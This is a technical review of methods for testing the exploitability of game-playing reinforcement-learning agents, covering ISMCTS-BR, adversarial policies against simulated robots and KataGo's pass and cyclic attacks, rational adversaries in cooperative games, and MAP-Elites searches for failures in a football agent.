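In the 2020 version of the paper, ISMCTS-BR learned to beat a chess agent that had trained for 50,000 batches of data, but not agents that had trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers suspected that ISMCTS-BR had no learning signal against the longer-trained agents, so its failure may not mean that longer training had made them robust.

The problem arises when an opponent loses every game. Its network then learns to predict −1 for all positions, so every move has the same average result in the search, and the search has no reason to prefer one over another. Policy-gradient methods have the same difficulty. They adjust a policy in proportion to

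$$(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

averaged over games, where $R$ is the result and $b$ is the expected result. If every game ends in a loss, $R$ and $b$ are both −1 and the average is zero. The opponent does not improve, whether the victim is perfect or loses to a trick that takes ten precise moves.

In the final version of the paper, Timbers and colleagues dropped chess but compared two AlphaZero-style Go agents that differed in how they learned to estimate results. The first agent won 23% of its games against the second in direct matches. But it looked better when tested with ISMCTS-BR, because the trained opponent won about 20% of games against the first agent and about 40% against the second.

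Neither figure demonstrates exploitability, because an opponent who plays each colour half the time and wins fewer than half the games scores below the value of the game. The team then trained the opponent in stages, first against an agent that used one simulation per move, then against agents that used 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This raised the opponent's win rate to around 90%, exposing a weakness that the earlier search had missed. If the players shared the colours equally, that win rate puts exploitability at 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

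The tester therefore needs to find out why a search failed. If the opponent's results never varied during training, the search was uninformative. If they were still improving at the end, the opponent needed more training. If they levelled off, the opponent may have found the best response or may have settled on a mediocre strategy. To check for software errors, the tester can run the same code on a victim with a known weakness, as Timbers and colleagues did with their simple poker players while developing the method.

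Even when the search succeeds, the learning curve is useful because it shows how hard the victim's worst case was to find, which matters if attackers have limited time. In Leduc poker, a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1 and an early CFR+ policy has 1.01, but ISMCTS-BR took much longer to exploit the CFR+ policy.

### Giving the search a better chance

Training first against easier versions of the victim gives the opponent wins to learn from. The tester can use earlier saved versions of any victim, as the attacks on the Go program KataGo did, or reduce the victim's visits if it uses search. The opponent should finish training against the full victim, which may not share the easier versions' weaknesses. The tester can also reward partial progress, such as capturing pieces in chess, and then judge the finished opponent only on actual results.

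Starting the opponent from imitation-trained weights helps for a similar reason. An opponent that starts with random moves may lose before it reaches any position where the victim is weak, while one that already plays like a person can reach those positions and sometimes win. The opponents that beat the best Pokémon agents in VGC-Bench started this way. But imitation may keep the search close to tactics people already use, so it is worth running some seeds from random weights too.

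Several seeds are necessary because training can settle on different strategies by chance. If each run has a 20% chance of finding an exploit, ten independent runs will all miss it only 11% of the time. More seeds do not solve the chess problem, where each run's chance of success may be close to zero.

Choosing the best of several runs also introduces a bias. Suppose ten opponents are equally good and each plays 1,000 games with payoffs between −1 and 1. The standard error of each average can be as large as 0.03, and the highest of the ten averages will then be about 0.05 too high. With 100,000 games each, this bias shrinks to about 0.005. A tester who cannot run that many games can choose the best opponent using one set of games and report its score from a second set.

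### Recent practice

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the method to games too large for exact calculation. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) tested agents that learn partly from games simulated by a neural network. Yu and colleagues tested NashPG. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) tested Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a game in which players bid on how many times a digit appears in all the hands combined.

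| Study | Games | Opponent's training | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holeček and Lisý | Goofspiel with 13 cards, Battleship | PPO, 3,000 gradient steps, ten seeds per seat | Best seed in each seat over 100,000 games, added across seats |
| Yu and colleagues | Liar's Dice, Battleship, no-limit hold'em | PPO, 10,000 updates, same network design as the victim | Average over five seeds |
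| Dewey and colleagues | Small versions of Liar's Poker | DQN, one million steps in each seat | Average of the last ten evaluations |

DQN is a standard method that learns a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. All three studies describe their results as lower bounds. Opponents often get much less training than the victim. Yu and colleagues gave their agents up to 250,000 updates and each opponent 10,000, or 4% as many. By contrast, for some sequential games in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games with continuous actions*, training took under four hours and the search for a best response took up to 12.

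Using the same budget for every victim makes a comparison fairer, but the ranking remains uncertain. If the search finds an exploitability of 0.2 for one agent and 0.4 for another, both values are only lower bounds, so the first agent could still be the more exploitable one. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran direct matches, which gave broadly the same order.

Trained-opponent tests and head-to-head matches can give different results. In Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý measured a NashConv of 0.17 for their method with R-NaD as its learning rule, and 0.50 for ordinary R-NaD with a store of past games. In head-to-head play, they saw no difference in win rate between their method and the ordinary ones. They consider the trained-opponent figure more reliable because a match measures strength against only one opponent.

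In a small two-player version of the game, with stakes scaled to dollars, Solly lost $4 per 100 hands to elite human players (standard error $10) and $12 per 100 hands to the trained opponent (standard error $3). The human match was too short to show whether Solly had a weakness, but the 1,000 hands against the trained opponent clearly revealed one.

Dewey and colleagues also tracked Solly's progress in the three-player game. The trained opponent won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The most it could win by bidding was 2 units. A network with layers four times as large did no better, so the small network's size is less likely to have limited the search, although both networks could share some other limitation. The minimax guarantee does not apply to three-player games, so the 0.25 measures only what one player can gain against two copies of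 Solly.

### Games that are partly cooperative

In a zero-sum game, an opponent that harms the victim helps itself. In driving, shared housework or any other task where both sides can lose, an opponent rewarded only for the victim's failure can simply wreck the task. A small game of the kind that Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use to explain the problem has these payoffs, which both players receive:

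| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to minimise the victim's score always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so good and bad victims get the same score. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage. It also happened in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where agents trained to do badly with unfamiliar partners learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish.

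Their solution is to require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner policy. In the small game, this rules out E, since C or D scores higher whatever the partner plays. If the victim always plays A, the worst rational partner plays D, which is the best response to B. The victim's score falls to 0, but it can learn from this failure. If it played A and B half the time each, it would average 0.5 with either C or D.

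In a zero-sum game, requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to some possible partner changes nothing, because the policy that hurts the victim most also earns the adversary the most against that victim.

Enforcing the requirement directly is hard, because it involves a search over all possible partners. Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) adds a third agent, the manipulator. The adversary trains mainly with the manipulator and tries only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator, in turn, learns to behave in whatever way will teach the adversary habits that fail with the victim. Write $\theta$ for the adversary's weights, $\phi$ for the manipulator's, $U$ for the adversary's reward and $V$ for the victim's. With step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, one round of the simplest version is

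$$\theta'=\theta+\eta_1\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\phi),\qquad \phi_{\text{new}}=\phi-\eta_2\nabla_\phi V(\text{victim},\theta').$$

The second equation works because $\theta'$ depends on $\phi$, so the manipulator's update accounts for how its behaviour will change what the adversary learns. The adversary then takes a real training step with the new manipulator. It also trains on some games with the victim, which are given a small weight. Without these games, the adversary might fail with the victim only because it had never played with such a partner. After training, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

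Lauffer and colleagues applied this to an Overcooked agent that scored 240 when it played with a copy of itself. It scored 4.6 with the rational adversary. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. A pair who both moved counterclockwise would do fine, so the failure comes from the agent's inability to adapt.

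They also used a simple game in which two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. They compared three kinds of adversary: an unrestricted one, a rational one that minimised the victim's score, and a rational one that maximised the victim's regret, measured against what another agent achieves with the same adversary.

| How the victim was trained | Score in training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational, minimises score | Rational, maximises regret |
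|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With a rational, regret-maximising adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary reduced both victims' scores to zero by collecting no coins. The adversary trained to minimise the score had almost no effect on the self-play victim, and a tester who stopped after that result might have called the victim robust. With regret as the objective, the search found a partner with whom that victim scored only 0.16. The objective therefore affects whether a search succeeds, as the curriculum did in Go.

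Rationality is a weak requirement, because the partner who justifies the adversary's behaviour can be very strange. The adversary could walk around a kitchen counterclockwise, as plenty of people would, but it could also follow a convention that no human uses.

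## Opponents that win by strange play in simulated robotics and Go

In a zero-sum game, the tester can let the opponent do anything the rules allow, so the opponent may learn a strategy that looks nothing like skilled play. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) were the first to demonstrate this, in *Adversarial Policies*, by attacking simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play and publicly released.

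### A blocker that never stands up

Most of the robots were humanlike, and each could observe its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo, a robot wins if it is still standing after its opponent falls.

The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained new opponents against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the training the victims had received. They used PPO with five random seeds and gave a reward only at the end of each game. Each run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

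In You Shall Not Pass, the best of these opponents won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The opponents trained as goalkeepers in Kick and Defend never stood up either, yet they did better than normal goalkeepers against most victims.

The results in Sumo were weaker. A robot loses at once if it falls, so the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the kneeling opponent won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary self-play opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules so that a robot lost if it fell before any contact, which was a draw in the original game. The victims had trained under the original rules, so they had less reason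 to avoid such falls.

### Why the runner falls

To find out whether the blocker was physically obstructing the runner, the team hid the blocker's position. The runner's network received fixed values for a typical starting position instead. These are the shares of games that the blocker won:

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
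| Adversarial | 86% | 1% or less |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did much worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of games against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore wins because of how the runner reacts to its position.

The blocker's unfamiliar position does not fully explain the runner's falls. Gleave and colleagues also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Both were unlike anything in the victims' training, yet each won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend, they won as many as 30% to 50%, so some victims had trouble with unfamiliar behaviour even when it had not been optimised to beat them.

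The team then recorded the 128 values in the hidden layers of each victim's network while the victim played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. Under this model, the values recorded against the adversarial opponent were the least probable, which suggests that this opponent pushed the network off-distribution. However, the values recorded against the random opponent were only slightly more probable, and that opponent almost never won in two of the three games.

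These victims therefore often fail against unfamiliar behaviour that was optimised to beat them, but rarely against other unfamiliar behaviour. Most strange positions are harmless, and training an opponent against the victim finds the few that are not. A tester who tries a few odd opponents by hand will probably miss them. An alarm triggered by unusual network activity would also go off for many harmless opponents.

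Self-play may have missed these positions because it improves a policy in small steps. A blocker that has learned to stand and tackle would probably do worse at first if it began to lie down, so training would reverse the change. Gleave and colleagues started their opponents from random weights, so the opponents could learn strategies very different from those produced by self-play.

The attack worked much less well in a version of Sumo with four-legged robots. The team suggests that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes. A four-legged opponent's joints account for 15 of the victim's inputs, compared with 24 for a human-like opponent. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the difference in results may not be due to the number of inputs.

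### Training an opponent for KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so it was unclear whether much stronger agents have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They estimated that without search, KataGo's network plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that with about 128 or more search visits per move, the program is stronger than any human.

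Wang and colleagues trained their adversary much as AlphaZero was trained, except that it played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its smaller network needed about 2% as much computation per position as KataGo's.

They also had to change the tree search, because AlphaZero's version would have wrongly modeled KataGo as playing like the adversary. As in ISMCTS-BR, the modified search draws the victim's simulated moves from the victim's own network. The attacker must therefore be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but does not need to see its weights.

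This search treats KataGo as though it plays without looking ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's own search at each of its simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the faster version.

The adversary started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full program. It could still learn from lost games because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board. The team trained the adversary on a curriculum, which for their most successful attack began with a small, early version of KataGo without search. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version, and so on through eleven networks. The team then raised the final network's visits in stages from 2 to 131,072, moving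 up each time the adversary's win rate reached 75%.

### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Players score points for the area of the board they control, White gets some extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. Training KataGo's network took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary used about 0.13% as much computation.

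The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters a few stones in KataGo's area. A human would regard these stones as lost, because KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo appears to be far ahead and passes. The adversary passes too, and the game ends. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, explain how the computer then scores the board:

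1. It removes only stones that are certain to die. The scattered stones could survive if KataGo chose not to attack them, so they stay.
2. It gives each player a point for every stone on the board.
3. It gives a player the points in an empty region only if that region touches no stones of the other colour.

The adversary scores the empty points in the corner because they border only its stones. The rest of the empty area borders stones of both colours and counts for neither player, so KataGo scores only for its stones and loses.

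In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, its network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so these positions are not too hard for a neural network to judge.

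Even a little search protects KataGo. At 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. It recovered to 88% when the adversary used the more accurate model of KataGo's replies, but fell to 8% when KataGo had 16 visits.

The team also tried simple strategies without learning. One that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. An older version of KataGo lost every game to an opponent that played entirely at random. Here, unfamiliar play was enough to expose a weakness without any optimisation. But none of the simple strategies worked well once KataGo searched with at least 4 visits, or once the team stopped it from passing too early.

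### The objection about scoring rules

Some Go players objected that the pass attack exploits a technicality. At the end of a game, people normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. Under that procedure, KataGo would have won easily.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its training games used various rule sets, and the one in the test was at least as common as any other. The network also receives the current rules as part of its input. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass more like a human, but the team had turned them off. Wang adds that KataGo can detect that passing would lose, but only with enough search to look that far ahead.

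This reply is convincing about exploitability, because exploitability depends on the rules of the game under test, and KataGo had trained to win under those rules. The objection still matters to anyone who wants to use the result, because the pass attack is not evidence that KataGo would lose to a person under human scoring, or that it would lose with a normal amount of search. Testers should therefore use the same rules and settings that the agent will have in deployment.

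### The cyclic attack

The team wanted to find a weakness that did not depend on passing, so they prevented KataGo from passing when doing so might affect the result. The pass attack then lost every game. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this adversary learned a different way to win.

This attack relies on how players capture stones. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the other player captures the whole group by filling all of them. The attack goes as follows:

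1. The adversary places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It fills the ring's liberties while KataGo, which evaluates the ring as safe, plays elsewhere.
5. It captures the ring, which usually decides the game.

In one game the team analysed, KataGo had 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started to build its small group at move 20 and to surround KataGo's ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found, but it did not, and the position was lost. In a typical game, KataGo predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often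 until the move before it.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

With each side playing Black and White equally often, the 95.7% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. The win rate at 10 million visits is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%. At that setting, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

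More search helps KataGo. In eight of ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But the adversary had learned to adapt to deeper search. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a weaker search, so KataGo had to look further ahead to avoid it. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

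The adversary lost some games because of its simplified model of KataGo. In four of the ten losses the team examined, it could have captured the ring but gave KataGo time to save it. In some of these, it had predicted that KataGo would miss the threat, as KataGo probably would without search.

The cyclic attack took much more computation than the pass attack. It used 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's network. The full run lasted 545 million training steps, and until nearly 500 million, the adversary did poorly whenever KataGo searched. A tester with less computation could easily have concluded that search made KataGo safe. Not all of the final training was necessary, however, since an earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

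### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

Wu proposed an explanation in a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, the network may pass a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties.

Suppose 20 stones form a line with 5 liberties, and no two stones share one. Counting the liberties from one end of the line to the other gives 5. If the stones form a ring instead, the count has no end to stop at. After 20 steps the total is 5, but after 40 the network has counted every liberty twice and the total is 10, which makes the group look much safer than it is.

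A more complex method could avoid this error, but training would rarely reward the network for learning it. Wu estimated that large rings of this kind whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right.

Some evidence supports him. Wang and colleagues changed a single stone in each position, which broke the ring but hardly affected the score or the best moves. But KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, and so did a few parts of the network's 26th layer, with no comparable change in the layer before.

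The convolutional design is probably not the whole cause. The researchers later trained a Go program that used a transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant points. The cyclic attack worked against that program too, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. Large rings are rare in self-play, which could affect either design.

### Other programs and human players

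Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary on two other strong Go programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These win rates are low, but even the best human players would rarely beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponent. Wu tested both programs on selected positions and found that they badly misjudged rings too, so the low win rates probably understate how vulnerable they are.

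People can use the attack as well. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then played without help from a computer. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, lists his results:

- He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.
- He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.
- He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but was still behind on points.
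- He beat JBXKata005 after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone.

Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several leading programs, including FineArt and Sai. This makes the weakness more serious, since an attacker who learns the attack on one program can use it against another without needing access to its network or many practice games.

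Go players had used KataGo for about three years, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before. The attack was far easier to repeat than to discover, and commenters on the forum version of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* disagreed about whether people could have found it unaided. One thought 100 good players testing 1,000 ideas could have done so in ten weeks. Another pointed out that many enthusiasts had already had years to look for such tricks.

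### A strong program that loses to a weak one

The adversaries that beat KataGo are poor Go players. Tony Wang, the lead author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and he beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

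The adversary's search modeled its human opponents as if they were KataGo, which may have made it play worse. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of them would have made much difference, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

Elo ratings cannot describe these results. The team estimates KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits, on a scale where the top human had 3,845. The adversary wins 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so its rating should be at least 620 points higher, at more than 5,100. By the Elo formula, the world's best player would beat the adversary less than once in 1,500 games, but a novice played it twice and won both games.

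The attack shows that a program can beat every top professional in ordinary play and still be part of a cycle. The cycle does not require a very weak player, because Pelrine beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and top professionals would probably beat Pelrine. The attack does not disprove the argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that cycles fade near perfect play, since KataGo may still be far from perfect.

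### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program should not count as superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat it. Critics replied that the credit belongs partly to the computer that found the attack, which used a lot of computing power and had unlimited access to a frozen copy of KataGo. The author compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess match. If the computer finds a flaw in the opponent's favourite opening, the player who exploits it still wins the game.

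The comparison is fair in that Pelrine had no help while he played, but it does not mean he is a better Go player than KataGo in general. Against opponents who do not know the attack, KataGo is as strong as it was before anyone discovered it.

Researchers on both sides of the attack now qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Gleave said that his team had started to use "typically superhuman", and Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". KataGo, for example, can beat the best professionals but lost 14 games out of 15 to an amateur.

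## Searching for many different failure situations

An opponent trained against a fixed agent is rewarded only for winning, so once it has one reliable way to win, it gains nothing by finding another. Wang and colleagues, for example, found the cyclic attack on KataGo only after they had blocked the pass attack and trained a second adversary. A developer who wants to repair an agent needs to know the range of its weaknesses, but this method finds them one at a time.

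One remedy is to automate the repetition. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study on testing the ice hockey video game NHL 26, trains agents one after another and gives each new agent no reward for strategies similar to those of earlier ones. The method is simple enough for game developers who don't specialise in reinforcement learning to use, but finding each additional strategy still requires another training run.

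Searching over situations often takes fewer resources. The tester starts the frozen agent from thousands of different positions and lets it play from each. A search that aims only to maximize the number of failures may return hundreds of versions of the same car crash. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that testers should look for varied and informative faults instead. Aiming for variety can also reveal more distinct failures. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) changed an existing tool to search for likely failures and varied test scenarios at the same time. The modified tool found up to 83% more unique failures in a self-driving car and up to 40% more in a parking agent.

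### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search is a family of evolutionary algorithms that look for a collection of high-scoring solutions that differ from each other in ways the user chooses. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described the most widely used of these algorithms, MAP-Elites. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer might want the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight, not only the fastest overall.

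For testing, a starting situation takes the place of the robot design, and the score measures how badly the agent does. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The tester picks a few features of a situation, such as traffic density and road surface, and divides their range into cells. The resulting grid is the archive, and each cell can hold one situation.
2. The algorithm generates some random situations, scores them and puts each in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, the one with the higher score stays.
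3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a copy of the situation there with small random changes. This is the mutation step.
4. It runs the agent in the new situation and records the score and the features.
5. If the matching cell is empty, the new situation goes in. If the cell is occupied, the new situation replaces the occupant only if its score is higher.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

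Suppose a situation with heavy traffic on a wet road scores 0.6, and a mutated copy with light traffic scores only 0.4. A search for the single worst situation might discard the copy. MAP-Elites instead compares the copy with the situation stored in the cell for light traffic on a wet road, and if that situation scores 0.3, the copy replaces it. A discovery in one cell can therefore help fill neighbouring cells. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching this way worked better than a separate search for each cell.

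Some cells may stay empty, either because no situation has those features or because the search failed to find one. Similarly, a cell may have a low score because the agent is reliable in that region or because the search missed the situations where it fails.

### How MADRID tested a football agent

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) used MAP-Elites to search for mistakes by TiZero, an agent that plays the football simulator Google Research Football. TiZero was then the strongest learned agent for the full 11-a-side game. Its developers had trained it for 45 days on a large distributed system, using self-play and a hand-designed series of increasingly hard tasks. Copies of one network control the ten outfield players, and the game's software controls the goalkeeper.

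In the search method, MADRID, a situation is a set of positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play runs from there until someone scores or 128 time steps pass, compared with 3,000 in a full game. Mutation adds random noise to all the positions. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups situations by the cell the ball is in.

The archive's third dimension is the reference policy, another agent whose play MADRID compares with TiZero's. MADRID used 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the simulator's easy, medium and hard built-in bots. The archive therefore had 160 × 51 = 8,160 places to fill.

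MADRID could not simply score a situation by the goals TiZero conceded, because in some positions any team would concede. It used regret instead. For a starting situation $\theta$, reference policy $\pi_R$ and target policy $\pi_T$ (here TiZero), the estimate is

$$\widetilde{\text{Regret}}(\theta)=V^{\theta}(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^{\theta}(\pi_T,\pi_T).$$

$V^{\theta}(\pi_A,\pi_B)$ is the average result for team A against team B from that situation, counting 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does. TiZero controls the opposing team in both terms, so the formula measures how much better the first team would have done if the reference policy had controlled it instead of TiZero.

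Exact regret compares TiZero with the best possible policy for the first team. Nobody knows that policy, so a reference policy's average advantage over TiZero gives only a lower bound on the regret.

Football in the simulator is partly random, so MADRID averaged four repetitions. Here is an invented example:

| Repetition | Reference policy against TiZero | TiZero against TiZero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
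| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 |

The estimated regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1, out of a possible 2. The number does not show what went wrong, so someone has to watch the games to find out. TiZero may have attacked badly where the reference policy attacked well, or TiZero's defenders may have been unable to handle the reference policy's style of play.

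### What the search found

In randomly drawn situations, TiZero's average regret was slightly below zero, meaning that it generally did a little better than the reference policies. Random testing therefore revealed no weakness on average.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version that kept the archive but filled it only with new random situations, without mutation. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind. Each full run of MADRID took about 8.5 days on one V100 graphics processor.

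In about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and in most of the other cases neither side scored. As reference policies, later versions of TiZero exposed larger regret than early ones, and the built-in bots were about as useful as versions from the middle of training.

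High-regret situations appeared across the pitch, and the worst tended to be near the opponent's goal. One had an estimated regret of 1.75 over four repetitions. This means that in three repetitions the reference policy scored and TiZero, playing in its place, conceded. In the fourth, either the reference policy scored or TiZero conceded, but not both.

The team then watched the highest-scoring situations and described 11 kinds of failure. The clearest were these:

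- **Own goals.** TiZero's players sometimes shot into their own net. From the same positions, the reference policies counterattacked and often scored.
- **Offside passes.** TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. The reference policy ran at the goal instead.
- **Slow attackers.** TiZero's players always sprint, and they defend mainly by blocking opponents instead of tackling them. In one game, an attacker walked the ball past three defenders and scored.

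In other situations, a TiZero player ran back and forth aimlessly, or the whole team ran the wrong way and left one attacker without support. TiZero also took shots from narrow angles or while sprinting, and it ignored teammates who were better placed. In comparisons with the built-in bots, its most common failure was hesitating in front of goal until a defender or the goalkeeper took the ball, while the bot would have shot immediately.

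Many of these are ordinary mistakes that a coach would recognise, and a developer could work on each one separately. An opponent trained only to win might never have revealed most of them, because it needs only one reliable way to score.

### How luck inflates the archive

MAP-Elites keeps the highest estimate in each cell, which causes the same upward bias as reporting the best of several trained opponents. With only four repetitions per estimate, the bias can be large.

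Suppose TiZero and a reference policy are equally good everywhere in a cell. Whichever one controls the first team, that team scores in 20% of games and concedes in 20%, and the other 60% have no goals. The true regret is zero, but an estimate from four repetitions has a standard error of about 0.45 and is positive 39% of the time. If the search tries five such situations independently, the best estimate is positive about 92% of the time. After 20 tries, the best estimate averages about 0.8.

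An archive could thus show a weaker policy beating TiZero in 90% of the archived situations even if TiZero had no weakness. The bias would be smaller if goals were rarer than in this example, and larger if the search tried more situations per cell.

The problem also gets worse as a search continues, because only an even luckier result can displace a lucky one. Flageat and Cully (2023) warn in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* that the final collection can consist mostly of lucky solutions that perform worse than their scores suggest. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) call such a collection an "illusory" archive in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*. In MADRID, the search sets the ball's position, so luck can distort only the score. If the features describe what the agent does during the game, luck can also put a situation in the wrong cell. Mazouni and colleagues used such features and avoided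 both problems by removing all randomness from their simulator, but a tester cannot do that if the randomness is part of the task.

The usual correction is to rerun every archived situation many times after the search and build a new archive from only the new results. Flageat and Cully take the median of 512 new runs. When regret is estimated from whole goals, the mean is a better choice, because the median can stay at zero even when one policy has a modest advantage. In the example above, 512 new runs would reduce the standard error from 0.45 to 0.04.

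*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) also recommends reporting how much of the original score disappears on retesting, which shows how much luck had inflated that score. Retesting all 8,160 places in MADRID's archive in this way would take about 8.4 million short games. A tester with less computing power could retest only the situations that will go into the report.

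Samvelyan and colleagues do not report such a retest. The 90% and 70% figures are therefore probably too high, but nobody can tell by how much without rerunning the situations.

Many of the weaknesses are probably still real. The version without mutation also kept the highest noisy scores, yet it did worse than MADRID. If high scores came only from luck, slightly changing a high-scoring situation would work no better than drawing a new one. This argument isn't conclusive, because mutation may also have led the search to situations with more variable results, which produce higher lucky scores. The videos are stronger evidence because they show consistent habits, sprinting at all times and blocking instead of tackling, which a few lucky goals could not produce.

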